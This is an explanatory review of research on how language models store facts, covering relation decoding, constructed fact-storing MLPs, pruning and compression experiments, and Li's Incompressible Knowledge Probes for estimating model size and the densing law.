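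The heads that read the relation reduce how much the model has to store for each fact. Picking one of about 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits, while picking one of 195 countries takes 7.6. The model can learn the list of countries once and use it for every landmark, much like the dictionary of values in Allen-Zhu and Li's bound. The remaining 7.6 bits have to come from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts, and only those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. Their preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

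Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a single formula for each relation. By the middle layers, a model has built up a vector s for a subject such as Miles Davis. For the relation "plays the instrument", the formula

o = βWs + b

should turn this vector into one that produces "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician, and β is a single number for the whole model. The researchers estimated W and b by measuring how the model's output changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples.

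"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" reports tests of 47 relations, mainly in a model called GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, a linear formula applied to the model's internal representation of the subject predicted the same next token as the full model for most subjects. The formula worked badly for other relations, such as a company's CEO, even though the model gave the right answers. One plausible reason is that many musicians play the same few instruments, while nearly every company has a different CEO.

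The formula decodes facts that the model has already retrieved. It was much less accurate when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's vector before the early layers had processed that vector. The formula is also a short description of the facts only for someone who already has the model and can calculate W from it. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 components, so W contains nearly 17 million numbers, while the dataset has fewer than 400 facts per factual relation on average. In a two-part code, W would take far more space than the answers.

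A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored her birthplace, or it may be inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method for separating exact recall from heuristics, guesswork and general language modelling. Exact recall depended on MLP layers in the middle of the model, as earlier studies had found, while late MLP layers at the last token were critical for heuristics and guesswork. An experiment that counts all correct answers as recall therefore mixes different mechanisms.

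The assumption about Swedish names could save space because it applies to many people, but only if the model doesn't also store each person's birthplace. If the model has memorised where Lindgren was born, the assumption may have helped it guess before it learned the fact, but the model still stores the answer.

### Fact stores built by hand

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford (2025) took the opposite approach and built a fact store. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, they calculated the weights of an MLP that stores almost any chosen set of facts. One part of the network turns the vector for a key, such as "France", into a short code, and the other part expands the code into the vector for the value, "Paris".

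The team's blog post, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, explains that the code can be short because it needs only on the order of log F numbers to keep F values apart. If the key and value vectors are spread evenly, the parameter count grows in proportion to F log F, the slowest growth the counting bound allows. A million facts then take about 2,000 times as many parameters as a thousand facts. If the value vectors are crowded together, the network needs more parameters.

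This construction fully explains how a network can store facts, and it would work just as well if the capital of France were Lima. It doesn't use relations between facts, so it saves no storage when they exist. A network built this way would store a million people's birthdates and continents of birth as two million separate entries, even if it also stored each person's country of birth.

One-layer transformers could answer more than 99% of questions using the constructed stores, but only after Dugan and colleagues removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and held fixed the parts of the attention mechanism that could have memorised the facts instead. In another experiment, they replaced one trained MLP with another that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without more training, so at least in this small model, the part that looks up facts is separate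 from the facts themselves.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a later construction that works inside transformers and uses 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions. Its capacity grows at the same rate as that of trained models, but this doesn't prove that trained models use the same method, because different mechanisms can have the same capacity.

### Which facts disappear first

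Another way to study storage is to remove part of a model and see what it forgets. Rounding weights to 4 bits, which reduced capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, makes every weight less precise. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to remove only the parts that few inputs use.

Their method relies on *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. If many texts depend on a direction, its curvature is high on average. If a direction matters only for one memorised passage, it barely affects the average, because other passages depend on other directions. The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three late layers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, they then removed directions with low curvature from the MLP weights.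 The model kept these shares of its original accuracy:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still understand factual questions and find answers in a text, so most of the damage was to its memory. Accuracy fell by 78% for the CEOs of companies but changed by only a few points for relations such as a country's largest city. The two relations differ in both how common they are in text and how easily other facts predict the answer, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

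Fragile knowledge does not necessarily consist of arbitrary facts. Any addition can be solved with a short rule, yet editing the model harmed its arithmetic more than its factual recall. In one example, the edited model reasoned correctly about three flocks of sheep but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or may need rarely used directions for precise calculation. They acknowledge that these directions could contain sophisticated structure rather than memorised items.

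Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, compressed the activations of Mistral-7B instead of editing its weights directly. They kept half of the directions in which the activations can vary. The standard method keeps those with the most variation, while their own method also considers how strongly each direction affects the loss. They tested the results on grammar and on several kinds of facts:

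| Test | Original accuracy | Standard method | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 84.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Categories (X is a Y) | 92.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Locations | 51.3% | 40.2% | 48.9% |
| Populations and distances | 52.8% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| Birth and death dates | 54.2% | 32.1% | 48.5% |
| All facts | 54.1% | 42.8% | 50.4% |

With the standard method, the model kept nearly all of its grammar but lost about a fifth of its accuracy on facts. Categories survived best and dates worst, which is roughly the order from structured to arbitrary. (The preprint's text gives somewhat smaller losses for dates and numbers than its own table, so the exact figures need some caution.)

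With the same number of directions as the standard method, the method of Shihab and colleagues kept most of the dates as well as the grammar. The standard method loses dates largely because it discards directions that vary little but matter for recalling them, so the loss does not show that dates need more room than grammar. These results are evidence about where a model represents different kinds of facts, and much weaker evidence about how many bits each kind takes.

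### How the table is read and what it contains

A phone book lists names in alphabetical order, with each person's number next to their name. That one sentence explains how to look up any number, but it contains none of the numbers.

A complete explanation of factual recall, like a two-part code, includes both an account of how the model retrieves facts and the facts themselves. The account of retrieval doesn't have to get longer as a model learns more facts of the same kind. A perfect 20-page explanation of how a model recalls birthdates would take 480,000 bits, at 3,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character. If the model had learned a million random birthdates, a complete description would need another 14.8 million bits to list them.

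Finding a shared mechanism therefore shortens the second part only if the mechanism derives facts. The linear maps found by Hernandez and colleagues read out what earlier layers have retrieved, so each person's instrument still needs an entry somewhere. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on a random knowledge graph learned to derive the answers to two-step questions from base facts. A description of that model can therefore omit the derived answers, but it must still list the base facts and the rule for combining them.

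The Google DeepMind team recommends studying the vectors that the lookup produces and how later layers use them, without examining how the lookup works. This could be enough to find out whether a person's nationality influences how a model answers a question about them. But it can't reveal everything the model knows about that person, because researchers have to test for each fact separately and could miss any they don't think to test for.

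## How released models do on facts that cannot be inferred

Researchers can question a released model and compare its answers with those of larger and smaller models, but they usually can't choose what it learns or check how often each fact appeared in its training text. In April 2026 Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, published 1,400 questions that a model should be able to answer only from memory. Li mainly wanted to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. The scores can also show whether newer models know more than older models of the same size, which is more relevant to compression.

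### Questions that resist inference

The largest group, 557 questions, comes from Wikidata and asks about institutions and places, most often for a founding year, such as 1810 for the town of Eliot, Maine. Another 345 questions name a computer scientist and ask for their subfield and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, but about 82% of its candidates were easy, whatever difficulty Li requested. Li added the other 97, partly by hand.

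Li removed questions that a rule could answer and those about machine-learning researchers, whose publication venues reveal their field. Li also excluded two-character Chinese names and names with a single initial, because several researchers may share them. Questions about places include a detail such as the region to distinguish, for example, one Putnam from another.

The remaining answers are not equally arbitrary. Li's figure of 9 bits for a founding year assumes that every year from 1500 to 2025 is equally likely. If 80% of the institutions date from 1900 or later, a good code needs only about 8 bits. A researcher's subfield takes only about 3.3 bits on average, because nearly all the researchers belong to one of 14 subfields and some subfields are much more common than others. A model that names the right subfield without any supporting evidence gets half a mark. Some of the hardest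 questions ask which country a mountain is in, and the language of the mountain's name may be a clue.

SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scored 18% on the most obscure questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20%. The smaller model presumably knows almost none of these facts, and Li acknowledges that scores at this level partly reflect lucky guesses.

### From size to score

Li sorted the questions by difficulty using a ladder of six models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the third model on the ladder answered it correctly and the second didn't. None of the six could answer the questions in level 7. Each level has 200 questions, and a model's score is its average accuracy over the seven levels.

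Across 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores fit the line

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds 15.9 percentage points. The line has an R² of 0.91. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from its score, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three.

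Some of this fit follows from how Li sorted the questions. Under that sorting, the smallest model on the ladder should get about one seventh of the marks, and the fifth, with a trillion parameters, about five sevenths. That is a rise of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase, close to what Li found. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model on the ladder got them right and a larger one got them wrong. The ladder models still affect the choice of questions when they are left out of the fit. The better evidence is that many other models, from 19 developers in all, lie near the same line.

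Li also excluded models that refused unusually often or had lost accuracy in later training. Across the 100 open models in a separate test of release dates, R² is 0.81.

Individual models can be far from the line. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 74.8%, which the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than five times larger but scored 60.1%, which the line predicts for a model with 181 billion. Pro scored 77.3% when it could reason before answering.

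### What the line implies for closed models

Li's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and reduced this to about 1.5 trillion. They found two main problems. The first was in the scoring, which subtracted a mark for each wrong answer. The code raised any negative score for a level to zero, although Li wrote that it didn't. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to model size. On a flatter line, a high score implies a much larger model. The second problem was in the questions, 131 of which they flagged as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places share a name.

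Li replied that no single estimate was honest and that the method could not yet reliably measure closed models. A revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval may be too narrow, because the line was fitted with very few open models above one trillion parameters.

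Pine AI's project documentation, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), mentions a newer estimator that gives a range to allow for refusals and holds some questions back. The documentation's sample output for GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, still shows 400 billion parameters, while the revised paper estimates 2.2 trillion. These estimates vary too much to support any conclusion about how many parameters a fact needs.

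### Size against release date

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law", under which the size a model needs for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Li denies that this applies to facts that cannot be inferred. If it did, three and a half months of progress would raise a model's score on them as much as doubling its size.

Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, using the equation

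accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months.

Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points, so the densing law predicts that scores at a fixed size will rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the same result in Li's first version by allowing for differences between developers and model families, leaving out the open models on the ladder, and changing the scoring. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero in every check.

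Li also collected scores that developers had published for other tests and estimated how they changed at a fixed size:

| Test | Open models | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
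| Li's questions | 93 | +0.09 |

SimpleQA is a useful check on Li's result because OpenAI wrote it without using Li's ladder of models. Its scores are consistent with that result, but ten models is a very small sample. The contrast with GPQA Diamond is large enough to be convincing, although developers choose which scores to publish. The evidence for the original densing law is weaker. According to Sturb and LawrenceC, Xiao and colleagues calibrated it with tiny models of their own and didn't control for some obvious alternative explanations.

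Li concludes that factual capacity does not compress, but the results are compatible with anything from no progress to newer models needing a fifth of the parameters for the same score. Over the 32 months, the measured trend adds up to about 4 points, as much as doubling a model's size. The top of the interval adds up to almost 11 points, as much as a fivefold increase in size.

The prediction Li rejected was also never plausible for facts. Under the densing law, a model from June 2026 should know as much as one 600 times its size from September 2023. If the older model stored 2 bits of facts per parameter, the newer one would have to fit over 1,200 bits into each parameter, which is usually stored in only 16 bits. Sturb and LawrenceC make the more general point that information theory rules out such a trend continuing for pure recall.

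### Incompressible facts in better-used parameters

Incompressibility alone doesn't imply a flat trend. Entropy sets the minimum number of bits needed to store a fact, but the number of parameters needed also depends on how many bits each parameter stores. Laboratory models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits in a 16-bit parameter, so better training might raise scores at a fixed size even if every founding year still took 9 bits. The lack of a clear trend is therefore evidence more about training methods than about the facts. It suggests that developers either haven't found a way to fit many more rare facts into a model of a given size or haven't tried.

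Scores also don't measure how many bits a model uses for each fact, and two models with the same score could use very different amounts. The answers to 1,400 questions at 9 bits each contain 12,600 bits, which would fit in about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But the questions are a sample from a far larger body of facts, and nobody knows how large it is or how much of each model grammar, code and other skills take up.

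We also can't determine from released models whether a better learner would need less space, because these models all learned mainly by predicting text and a different method might do better. And because Li removed questions whose answers follow from other facts, we can't use the trend to judge whether newer models save more space on structured facts.

### Other reasons for a high or low score

Some models refuse to answer when they are unsure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On Li's line, a drop that large corresponds to a model 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the level 5 questions and its predecessor only 15%, so most of the difference may come from caution. Li can't be sure that the newer model still knows what the older one knew.

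If newer open models refuse more often, refusals could hide a real increase in how much they store. Li's regressions control for whether a model reasons before answering and whether it uses a mixture-of-experts design, but not for refusals. The first version scored a refusal above a wrong answer and didn't find a clear trend either. But under both scoring rules, a model that knows an answer and refuses to give it gets no credit for knowing it.

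Reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models. Most of the gain came from questions of medium difficulty, and there was none on the hardest ones. As with reversed facts, a model's direct answers can understate what it has stored.

How often a fact appears in the training text matters too. Across 78 of the Wikidata questions, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with views of the relevant Wikipedia page. Models did about 20 points better on the founding years of journals than expected from how well known the journals were, and 31 points worse on the founding years of places. Li suggests that publication dates appear near a journal's name wherever people cite its articles, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

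A model with spare capacity may therefore still miss a small museum's founding date, because the date probably appears in its training text far less often than the hundreds of times laboratory models needed to learn a fact. Size could still predict the score if larger models learn more from each exposure. Li cites work by Chang and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. Size and score are related, but the relation doesn't directly measure capacity.

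The choice of training text could also hide progress. A reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's analysis doubted that training on very obscure facts is worth the money, compared with training on synthetic data or tasks with checkable answers. If developers have shifted toward those alternatives, models could have become better at storing facts while seeing fewer of the ones Li asks about.

Across mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts scores with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the number of parameters active at a time. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the active counts lie in a narrow range, which automatically lowers R². In the first version, size estimates based on active parameters had only slightly larger errors than those based on total parameters (a factor of 1.69 instead of 1.49).

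The choice between active and total parameters has a large effect on the test of release dates. With active parameters, scores at a fixed size rise by 0.84 points a month, about two thirds of what the densing law predicts. Newer models more often use mixtures of experts, so counting only their active parameters makes them seem to know more for their size. A question about storage should use total parameters, because the inactive experts hold facts too.

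### Text that is hard to memorise

Another way to study released models is to check how accurately they reproduce passages from their training text. For a wide range of open models, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, compared this accuracy with how compressible the text is. Their memorisation score, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) explains, is the Levenshtein distance between the model's output and the original, which is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. A high score therefore means poor memorisation.

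Huang and colleagues found no reliable relation between entropy and memorisation score when they measured the entropy of each passage separately. When they measured it over whole sets of passages, the score rose linearly with entropy. One likely reason is that a short passage contains too few tokens for a good estimate. An entropy estimate based on token counts can't exceed log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits per token for a 50-token passage, however unpredictable the passage is. Pooling many passages removes this limit, but it also averages out the differences between them, so a relation that fits sets closely may not predict how well a model will reproduce a particular passage.

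The linear relation doesn't prove that models have stored the low-entropy passages. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* contrasts the digits of π, which people must learn by rote, with rhyming lyrics in a familiar language, which they can reconstruct from a few keywords. A model can likewise reproduce a predictable passage while storing very little about it. Even if it stored the same number of bits about every passage, it would make more mistakes on the less predictable ones.

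Models can memorise high-entropy strings faster than low-entropy ones. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models learned random strings of letters. Some strings used all 26 letters equally often, while others had extra "a"s, which lowered their entropy. At first the models did better on the low-entropy strings, because guessing "a" was often right. Once they began to memorise, they learned the high-entropy strings faster. Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, perhaps because most passages in ordinary training text probably don't appear often enough for a model to get far beyond guessing.

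The entropy of a passage is also a poor indicator of whether its facts are arbitrary. Suppose a 40-token biography uses standard phrases and includes a three-token birth date. A model that gets only the date wrong reproduces 37 of the 40 tokens, so it seems to have memorised the text well even though it has not stored the one fact that nobody could infer.
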